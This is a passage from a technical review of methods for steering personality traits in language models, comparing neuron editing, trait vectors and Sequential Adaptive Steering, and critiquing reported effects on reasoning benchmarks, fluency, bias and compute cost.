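Deng and colleagues combine traits by editing the neurons for both at once. In one example, a model made extraverted and neurotic considers approaching an influential person at a social event. The answer from NPTI, their neuron-editing method, expresses excitement and then worry about saying something stupid. They write that the answer from the simple prompt shows extraversion but not neuroticism. But in that answer, the speaker breaks off to hyperventilate and then tells itself to calm down, which most readers would call anxious.

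Some neurons must belong to sets for both traits, and the two edits can conflict on them. If a neuron is in both the extraverted set and the calm set, for example, the push toward extraversion raises it and the push toward neuroticism clamps it. NPTI's extraversion edit involves about 52,000 neurons and its neuroticism edit about 36,000. If the two selections were independent, around 4,000 neurons would be in both, and perhaps half of those would be edited in conflicting ways. Deng and colleagues give no rule for these cases, so the result may depend on which edit the code applies last.

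DPN-LE wouldn't have this difficulty, because it has no clamp. If two traits share a neuron, the edit can add γ₁s₁ + γ₂s₂ to its value. The combined edit is a fixed vector in each layer, the sum of the two traits' vectors, and it would interfere in the same way as two trait vectors do. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### Why trait vectors interfere

Suppose the residual stream has two entries, the extraversion vector is e = (1, 0), and the agreeableness vector is a = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and they overlap because the model associates being sociable with being nice. Suppose also that each trait's rating changes by the distance the stream moves along that trait's vector. Then adding αe + βa changes the extraversion rating by α + 0.6β and the agreeableness rating by 0.6α + β.

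| Goal | α, β | Change in extraversion | Change in agreeableness | Length of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both up by 2, simple addition | 2, 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Extraversion up by 2, agreeableness down by 2, simple addition | 2, −2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Both up by 2, corrected | 1.25, 1.25 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Extraversion up by 2, agreeableness down by 2, corrected | 5, −5 | 2 | −2 | 4.5 |

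With simple addition, the friendly extravert overshoots and the hostile extravert gets only 40% of the intended change. Solving the two equations for α and β corrects both, and Huang and colleagues did this with five vectors on Mistral. But the hostile extravert then needs a push twice as long as the friendly one. Profiles that go against the model's associations will always need longer pushes, which reduce fluency more.

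Another remedy is to remove the overlap. Subtracting from a the part that lies along e, and scaling what remains to length 1, gives a′ = (0, 1). Adding a′ no longer affects extraversion, but adding e still raises agreeableness by 0.6 per unit, because the model still represents agreeableness along a. With settings of 2 for e and −2 for a′, extraversion rises by the full 2 but agreeableness falls by only 0.4.

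So perpendicular vectors don't guarantee independent traits. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) also found this in experiments, according to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The Big Five directions in language models overlapped, and making them perpendicular didn't make their effects on behavior independent.

### Sequential Adaptive Steering

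The calculation assumes that the model simply adds up the pushes. In a real model, the first vector also changes what every later layer computes. If the second vector is applied several layers later, the residual stream there is unlike anything in the data used to train that vector. Sequential Adaptive Steering (SAS), the method in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, addresses this by including such streams in the second vector's training data.

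1. The developer takes about 10,000 high-trait and low-trait samples per trait from BIG5-CHAT and chooses a layer for each trait. The choice relies on the Fisher ratio, which is the squared distance between the two groups' averages along the probe's direction, divided by the sum of their variances. If the averages are 5 and 3 and both variances are 1, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. The layer with the highest ratio wins, with the first and last few layers excluded.
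2. A logistic probe learns to separate high from low on the first trait, using the ordinary residual stream. Its weights, scaled to length 1, become the first vector, v₁.
3. For the second trait, the developer runs the samples through the model twice, once unchanged and once with α₁v₁ added at the first trait's layer. The strength α₁ is random, within a range that keeps the text stable. The second probe trains on both sets together.
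4. Each further probe trains in the same way, on ordinary streams and on streams that all the earlier vectors have shifted.
5. A grid search finds the usable range of α for each trait. The upper limit is the setting with the highest trait rating before perplexity rises by 50% or an F1 score for text quality drops by 25%. The lower limit is the smallest setting with a statistically significant effect.
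6. When the model writes, the developer adds every vector at its own layer, at every token.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. A value of 10 means each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely options.

Because the strengths in step 3 are random, how far the stream has moved along v₁ is unrelated to whether a sample is agreeable, so the second probe learns to ignore that movement. It ends up nearly perpendicular to the shift that v₁ causes, much like a′ in the example. SAS has an advantage over simple geometry here because the probe is trained on the shift as it appears at the second layer, after the layers in between have transformed it. The paper reports that the similarities between the five vectors fell sharply.

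In SAS, as in the example, the second vector no longer disturbs the first trait, but the first vector can still disturb the second trait, so the developer may have to turn up the second slider to compensate. The sliders are also not fully modular, because adding a trait at an early layer would change the streams on which the probes for all later layers were trained, and those probes would need retraining.

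### Results for SAS against simple addition

The main test used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and one profile, with high extraversion and neuroticism, low agreeableness and the other two traits unchanged. The model answered each of the 44 BFI items with a short sentence, and GPT-4 rated the sentences from 1 to 5. Simple addition here means adding vectors from probes trained separately on the ordinary stream. The last row uses randomly chosen layers.

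| Method | Extraversion (target: high) | Neuroticism (high) | Agreeableness (low) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| SAS | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Simple addition | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The three changes in the intended direction add up to 3.30 points for SAS, 0.73 for simple addition and 0.01 for random layers. The profile is difficult because models tend to associate extraversion with being calm and friendly.

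It is less clear how much of the lead comes from the training procedure. Simple addition raised perplexity by 173%, well beyond the 50% limit set for SAS, so its strengths were evidently too high. That might also explain its small effect on the traits, because a judge can't detect much personality in incoherent text. DPN-LE's extraversion score collapsed in the same way at γ = 1.5. A fair comparison would tune the three strengths for simple addition under the same limits. SAS does better at every level in the paper's chart of trait rating against perplexity, but the poster version of *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* labels the chart a sweep of a single probe, so it doesn't test combinations.

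The last row suggests that the choice of layers matters at least as much as interference between vectors, which the paper calls the main bottleneck. Using random layers raised perplexity about as much as SAS did and had almost no net effect on the profile.

The sample answers show side effects. When given the item about having few artistic interests, the steered model called itself a diva who always has to be the star of the show. This answer is very extraverted and does not mention art, although the profile specified no change in openness.

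In tests on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with the same three-trait profile, SAS again moved all three traits in the intended direction. The paper also acknowledges that the maximum safe strength for each trait falls as more traits are active. A setting that gives an extraversion rating of 4 on its own may be too strong when four other vectors are active, so a developer would have to calibrate the profile as a whole.

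### Extracting a direction for the combination

A developer could also extract a single vector for a combination of traits instead of combining separate vectors. Zai and colleagues tried this with eight "cognitive functions" from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as exploring possibilities or checking logical consistency. Psychologists have not validated these functions nearly as well as the Big Five, and the researchers use them only as convenient labels.

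They built a collection of more than 2,100 fictional characters, each with a self-description and a score on every function. For a single function, they took the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters, had the model answer questions as each one, and subtracted the average activations. For a pair of functions, they did the same after ranking the characters by the sum of the two scores. They then asked how closely a weighted sum of the two single vectors could match the joint one:

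u₁₂ ≈ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

The joint vector has length 1, so the leftover part's length ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no match). Over 12 pairs, that length averaged 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. For vectors from unrelated pairs, the figures were 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38.

Zai and colleagues call the leftovers substantial, but a length of 0.38 means the joint vector is only about 22 degrees away from the best weighted sum. Some of that gap could be noise, since each average comes from just ten characters. Comparing two vectors for the same function, each from a different group of characters, would show how much noise to expect. It would also help to test whether steering with the weighted sum works as well as steering with the joint vector, which they didn't do. They steered with a joint vector for only one pair, on Llama, and both scores moved as intended on a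 self-report questionnaire.

In their single-function results, the vectors could lower scores much further than they could raise them. The unedited models already scored between 64 and 90 out of 100, and no vector raised a score by more than 10.8 points, while the largest drop was about 45. A wide range of scores may therefore lie almost entirely on one side of the model's normal behavior, which is why tests of both poles, like those in *The Steerable Self*, matter.

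### Extreme and moderate targets

SAS's results are for an extreme profile. Its perplexity rose by 46% and its F1 score fell by 23%, both just inside the limits, so the sliders were close to the end of their range. Deng and colleagues' combined examples also show pronounced traits. The best evidence for setting moderate levels across a whole profile is still Huang and colleagues' matching of 200 real people, although they tested it on the same questionnaire they used for calibration.

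For single traits, DPN-LE's lower settings and Blas and colleagues' ten-step sweeps both produced intermediate averages, but an average can hide how much the answers vary. Suppose a developer wants a model halfway between introverted and extraverted, and a judge rates ten of its answers. Ten ratings of 3 average 3, but so do five ratings of 1 and five of 5. The first model is consistently moderate, while the second is strongly introverted in half its answers and strongly extraverted in the rest. The variance is 0 for the first and 4 for the second, but Zheng and colleagues don't report variance in their strength table. A strength control that only changes how often the extreme character appears would work for simulating a varied group of survey respondents, but not for playing a single character in a game.

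## Costs in fluency, reasoning, safety and compute

At high strengths, DPN-LE turns a model's text into gibberish. A milder edit can leave the text readable and still make the model worse at other tasks. Two papers report very different results for this effect with NPTI on the same model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

Deng and colleagues switched on each of their ten edits in turn and tested the model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.3 percentage points to a loss of 4.1. Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same benchmark and found losses of 5 to 66 points.

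| Edit toward | Original test (unedited model: 77.9%) | Rerun (unedited model: 75.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| High openness | −0.8 | −17.6 |
| Low openness | −4.1 | −66.0 |
| High conscientiousness | +0.3 | −5.2 |
| Low conscientiousness | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| High extraversion | −1.2 | −14.6 |
| Low extraversion | −3.4 | −60.3 |
| High agreeableness | −1.1 | −15.1 |
| Low agreeableness | −3.2 | −33.2 |
| High neuroticism | −2.4 | −27.6 |
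| Low neuroticism | −0.5 | −15.1 |
| Average, high poles | −1.0 | −16.0 |
| Average, low poles | −2.6 | −40.8 |

The test set has 1,319 problems, which gives each accuracy figure a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so several of the original changes could be due to chance. In the rerun, the model with low openness solved only 9% of the problems.

The edits rank in nearly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical order). In both, low openness did the most damage, followed by low extraversion and low agreeableness, and high conscientiousness did the least. A coding error that simply scrambled the model would probably not produce this match, so the two teams probably measured the same effect but found very different sizes.

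### Possible causes of the disagreement

One possible cause is the strength of the edit. Zheng and colleagues set γ to 1.4 for every trait. Deng and colleagues also give 1.4 in their text, but their charts show a separate final γ for each trait, so some of the original edits may have been weaker. This could matter a lot for openness, which lost fluency at a lower strength than the other traits under DPN-LE.

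But strength can't fully explain the difference in losses. The original paper uses agreeableness to illustrate the choice of γ, so γ was presumably 1.4 for that trait in both tests. The losses still differ by 14 points for high agreeableness and 30 points for low agreeableness.

The prompts may also have differed. Deng and colleagues used Meta's published configuration for GSM8K, which puts eight worked solutions before each problem. Zheng and colleagues don't describe their prompt or how they extracted the final number from each answer. Worked solutions show a model how to lay out its reasoning. Without them, a model edited to be reserved might give only a short answer and skip the steps. A strict extraction program could also miss a correct answer because of how the edited model phrased it. The unedited model scored almost the same in both tests, but the prompt could still matter much more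 for an edited model.

The third possibility is that the rerun used a slightly different edit. DPN-LE changes neurons after the gate and NPTI changes them before it, so reusing one method's code for the other would alter the edit. Zheng and colleagues copied NPTI's trait and fluency scores from the original paper, so we don't know whether their version produced the same personality or equally fluent text.

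The original fluency score was nearly perfect, which is surprising for a model that can hardly do school math. It is possible because one wrong step ruins a solution. If a problem takes five steps, a drop in the success rate per step from about 94% to 62% lowers accuracy from 75% to 9%. Even that drop per step is severe for a model that otherwise writes normally.

Nobody has tested these explanations, so most of the gap remains unexplained. They could be tested with little compute by running the original code with and without worked solutions at each candidate strength, and recording both fluency and math accuracy for each run.

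Zheng and colleagues suggest that low poles reduce performance more because the model has to suppress its normal way of writing. Their results for DPN-LE don't fit this explanation, since its performance fell more at the high poles.

### A third team's results for NPTI

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied NPTI to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. All ten edits lowered all four models' accuracy on BBH, a collection of hard multi-step reasoning problems. The edit toward low extraversion lowered accuracy the most, by an average of 39.5 points from a starting average of about 62%.

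This makes the large losses in the rerun more believable. It also weakens the explanation based on worked solutions, because the BBH prompts contained examples too.

However, the same study's results are questionable on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. Deng and colleagues found that NPTI changed the strict IFEval score by between +0.4 and −5.2 points. Chen and colleagues found that every edit raised it, by 10.9 to 15.1 points on average. The unedited LLaMA model scored 75.8% in the first study and only 39.9% in the second, so something in the second setup evidently lowered its score. The edits may have raised the score by partly reversing that effect, and the BBH losses could also depend on the setup.

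IRiS, which changes neurons by nearly the same rule as NPTI, lowered GSM8K scores by at most 9.5 points in Wei and colleagues' tests. This drop is closer to the original figures for NPTI than to those from the rerun.

The studies agree more on which traits matter. Chen and colleagues compared accuracy at the high and low poles of each trait. Across their models and benchmarks, the gap averaged 12.0 points for openness and 11.7 for extraversion, but 4.0 for neuroticism, the only trait whose low pole did better overall. They relate this pattern to human psychology, where openness is associated with intelligence and anxiety interferes with thinking.

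A simpler explanation is that some personalities lead a language model to write out more of its reasoning, which helps it get the right answer. Deng and colleagues noticed that the conscientious model explained its answers in detail, while the neurotic one sounded anxious and unsure of its explanations. The neurotic model also had the largest drop they reported on CommonsenseQA, at 7.0 points. Comparing solution lengths under each edit would help test this explanation.

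The costs may be smaller in larger models. Chen and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the effects on reasoning were largest at 7 billion parameters and much smaller at 14 billion. But in Li and colleagues' tests, a prompt for high neuroticism badly hurt even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA's performance in math.

A developer can also avoid some of the loss in performance by changing the edit for each question. Chen and colleagues built a system that retrieves a suitable personality for each question, and it did better than the best single personality. This works for an assistant whose tone may vary, but not for a character who should stay anxious while doing arithmetic.

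### What DPN-LE loses

Zheng and colleagues designed DPN-LE to do less damage by editing fewer neurons. They tested it on GSM8K and two sets of factual questions: HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and TriviaQA, which mostly requires recalling one. The table gives the average change in percentage points for the high and low poles. The NPTI figures come from their rerun of that method.

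| Benchmark | NPTI, high / low | DPN-LE, high / low | Weighted DPN-LE, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | −16.0 / −40.8 | −10.3 / −5.1 | −7.1 / −5.9 |
| HotpotQA exact match | +0.5 / −1.5 | −1.6 / −1.4 | −1.0 / −1.0 |
| TriviaQA exact match | −5.1 / −6.5 | −6.2 / −8.2 | −4.0 / −5.9 |

Both versions of DPN-LE lost much less than NPTI on the math benchmark GSM8K. On TriviaQA, the plain version lost slightly more than NPTI, although it edits far fewer neurons, and the weighted version did better than NPTI by only about a point. So the evidence that a sparse edit protects a model's abilities comes almost entirely from the disputed GSM8K rerun. DPN-LE would be the more damaging method if measured against NPTI's original GSM8K results.

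The TriviaQA figures also look inconsistent. The unedited model scored 66.4 for exact match but 60.6 for F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. F1 shouldn't be lower, because an exact match gets full credit on both measures. The scores probably follow different rules from the ones the paper describes.

A bigger problem is that all the DPN-LE losses were measured at γ = 0.8. At that strength, its average trait score is 8.02, or 7.84 for the weighted version. The adjective prompt scored 8.69 in the same study, and DPN-LE's headline score of 9.11 mostly comes from higher strengths. The comparison is therefore between a moderate DPN-LE edit and a strong NPTI edit, and DPN-LE's smaller losses could partly reflect the weaker personality it induces.

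For three of the ten poles, DPN-LE's math losses and headline trait scores come from the same setting, because its best strength was 0.8. It lost 6.0 points for high extraversion, 15.6 for high openness and 18.8 for high neuroticism, while NPTI lost 14.6, 17.6 and 27.6 in the rerun. DPN-LE's average loss was 13 points compared with 20 for NPTI, a much smaller advantage than in the overall averages. For the other seven poles, the headline settings are 25% to 88% stronger than the ones used for the math test.

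A weaker edit doesn't always preserve more accuracy. Weighted DPN-LE makes smaller changes than the plain version at the same γ, but for low extraversion its GSM8K accuracy fell 17.9 points, compared with 13.2 for the plain version. Developers should therefore measure accuracy at the exact setting they plan to use.

Neither neuron paper reports GSM8K results with a personality prompt. Prompts can also damage reasoning, so their results don't show whether a neuron edit damages it more or less than prompting for the same personality.

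### Fluency at the chosen settings

The next table gives average fluency, on a scale from 2 to 10, at the strengths each team chose for its main results. The last column converts the shortfall from 10 into the average points lost per answer on the judge's scale of 1 to 5. The DPN-LE figure comes from Zheng and colleagues, and the others from Deng and colleagues.

| Method | Fluency | Points lost per answer |
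|---|---|---|
| Adjective prompt | 9.94 | 0.03 |
| PAS | 9.94 | 0.03 |
| P² prompt | 9.92 | 0.04 |
| NPTI | 9.86 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.84 | 0.08 |
| DPN-LE | 9.08 | 0.46 |
| ActAdd | 8.87 | 0.57 |

A reader would hardly notice the difference among the first five methods. Preserving text quality is easy for PAS because it barely changes the model's personality. DPN-LE loses an average of nearly half a point per answer. Zheng and colleagues describe this as preserving text quality, but in their own rerun both prompts scored clearly higher, at 9.83 and 9.90.

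DPN-LE's fluency ranged from 8.56 for openness to 9.80 for neuroticism. At the strength used for the math test, it was about as fluent as NPTI but induced personality less strongly.

In the original tests, ActAdd's fluency also varied far more between answers than the other methods' fluency did, but this is weak evidence about better-built trait vectors.

### Knowledge, assistant tasks and bias

Among the studies covered here, only Handa and colleagues compare the side effects of mean-difference vectors, LoRA and few-shot prompting. They used three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; GAIA, which has tasks for a general assistant; and BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes. The table gives the average change in percentage points across the five traits, with the range in brackets.

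| Model and method | MMLU | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, few-shot prompt | −7 (−8 to −6) | +8 (+6 to +9) |
| Gemma-2-2B, LoRA | −7 (−15 to +1) | −6 (−8 to −4) |
| Gemma-2-2B, vector | −26 (−45 to −3) | −7 (−13 to −4) |
| LLaMA-3-8B, few-shot prompt | −2 (−4 to 0) | −2 (−6 to 0) |
| LLaMA-3-8B, LoRA | −1 (−3 to +1) | +2 (0 to +4) |

On Gemma, vectors reduced MMLU accuracy more than three times as much as LoRA did, and LoRA reduced it no more than few-shot prompting did on average. For conscientiousness, the vector lowered accuracy by 43 points, while LoRA induced the trait more strongly and slightly raised accuracy. These results don't support the paper's abstract, which associates LoRA with degraded performance and calls the vectors lightweight and competitive, or its discussion, which places vectors in a middle position.

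The largest loss, 45 points for the agreeableness vector, probably occurred because the steered model often failed to give a usable answer, rather than because it lost knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%. To lose 45 points and still score 25%, the model would have to start at 70% or more, which is high for a 2-billion-parameter model of that generation.

The strength settings may partly explain the loss of accuracy. Handa and colleagues chose them by how well they induced the trait and set no limit on how much accuracy could fall. Lower strengths might have kept most of the MMLU score, but they would also have reduced trait gains that were already smaller than those from LoRA.

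Most of the smaller differences in the table could be chance. The MMLU sample had 350 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 points, and the GAIA sample had 53 tasks. Few-shot prompting's gain of 8 points on GAIA is about four more tasks solved in a single run. Each method also had its own baseline, so the figures are more reliable for comparing a method with its baseline than for ranking methods. Only the vectors' loss on MMLU is large enough to stand out despite these problems.

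BBQ's ambiguous questions can't be answered from the text, so the correct response is that there isn't enough information. For example, a passage might mention a young man and an old man in a phone shop, and the question might be which one struggled with the technology. A positive score means the model tends to choose the stereotyped answer, a negative score means it tends to choose the opposite, and zero means no bias in either direction.

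| Trait | Gemma, few-shot | Gemma, LoRA | Gemma, vector | LLaMA, few-shot | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −2.7 | −9.4 | +5.1 | +3.8 | +4.7 |
| Agreeableness | −0.3 | −6.0 | −29.7 | −2.4 | +16.4 |
| Neuroticism | +7.3 | −14.3 | −29.7 | −0.9 | +8.8 |
| Openness | +1.9 | +22.3 | −1.9 | +13.1 | +6.3 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.1 | −12.4 | +22.1 | +10.3 | +8.3 |

The average absolute change on Gemma was 2.7 points for few-shot prompting, 12.9 for LoRA and 17.7 for vectors. No trait moved the score in the same direction under every method and model, so it isn't safe to assume, for example, that agreeable models are less biased.

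Handa and colleagues also report the changes in bias without the starting scores, so it's unclear whether bias got better or worse. A change of −29.7 would remove the bias of a model that started at +29.7, but it would give an unbiased model a strong bias in the opposite direction. Both vectors produced a change of −29.7, which suggests that the model ended at the same score under each, possibly zero because it no longer chose either person.

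*Persona Non Grata* compared imposing personas through prompts and through added vectors, and found that the choice of method can also affect how readily a model complies with harmful requests.

### Data, time and access

Deng and colleagues timed several methods on one A800 graphics card. The preparation times below are their times per question multiplied by the 36,000 questions for one trait.

| Method | Data for one trait | Preparation | Time per answer | Access needed |
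|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective prompt | none | none | 0.08 s | prompt only |
| LoRA | 36,000 questions | 2.6 hours | 0.08 s | weights or a fine-tuning service |
| NPTI | 36,000 questions | 1.1 hours | 0.09 s | model internals |
| PAS | questionnaire answers | 2.8 hours | 2.02 s | model internals |
| DPN-LE | 1,000 pairs of prompts | 2,000 prompts to read | not reported | model internals |
| Mean-difference vector | about 400 pairs of answers | reading the texts, then tuning | not reported | model internals |

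The data figure for the vector comes from Handa and colleagues, who trained their LoRA adapters on only the high-trait half of the same answers. The much larger LoRA figure in the table is therefore the amount of data one team chose to use, and LoRA can be trained on less.

NPTI's search takes about 1.5 hours less per trait than fine-tuning, but each answer takes about 0.01 seconds longer. At that rate, the extra time would cancel the saving after roughly 540,000 answers. The published times are rounded to two decimals, so the true slowdown could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 25%. Either way, the difference in compute is too small to be a reason to choose one method over the other for most uses.

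PAS took about 25 times as long per answer as the adjective prompt. Shifting a few attention heads requires very little arithmetic, so most of the delay probably comes from the implementation, and a better one should be much faster. DPN-LE and mean-difference vectors are also fixed additions, so they should add very little time.

Storage varies much more. A trait vector for one layer of LLaMA-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes. DPN-LE stores about 1,400 values and their positions. A rank-64 adapter like the ones Handa and colleagues trained has about 168 million numbers, or 336 megabytes at two bytes each. This is only 2% of the model's size, but the total becomes large for a game with hundreds of characters, each with its own adapter.

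The table leaves out the search for a good strength, which neuron edits and vectors both require. Testing five strengths at both poles of all five traits on PersonalityBench takes 4,500 answers and 9,000 ratings, because a judge model rates each answer once for the trait and once for fluency. Generating the answers would take only about seven minutes at NPTI's speed, so the judge may cost more than running the edited model.

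Limited access to a model may rule out some methods. Prompting works with any chat model, including closed models, whose weights are not released. Some companies also let customers fine-tune their closed models. Neuron edits, PAS and added vectors usually require hosting an open-weight model.
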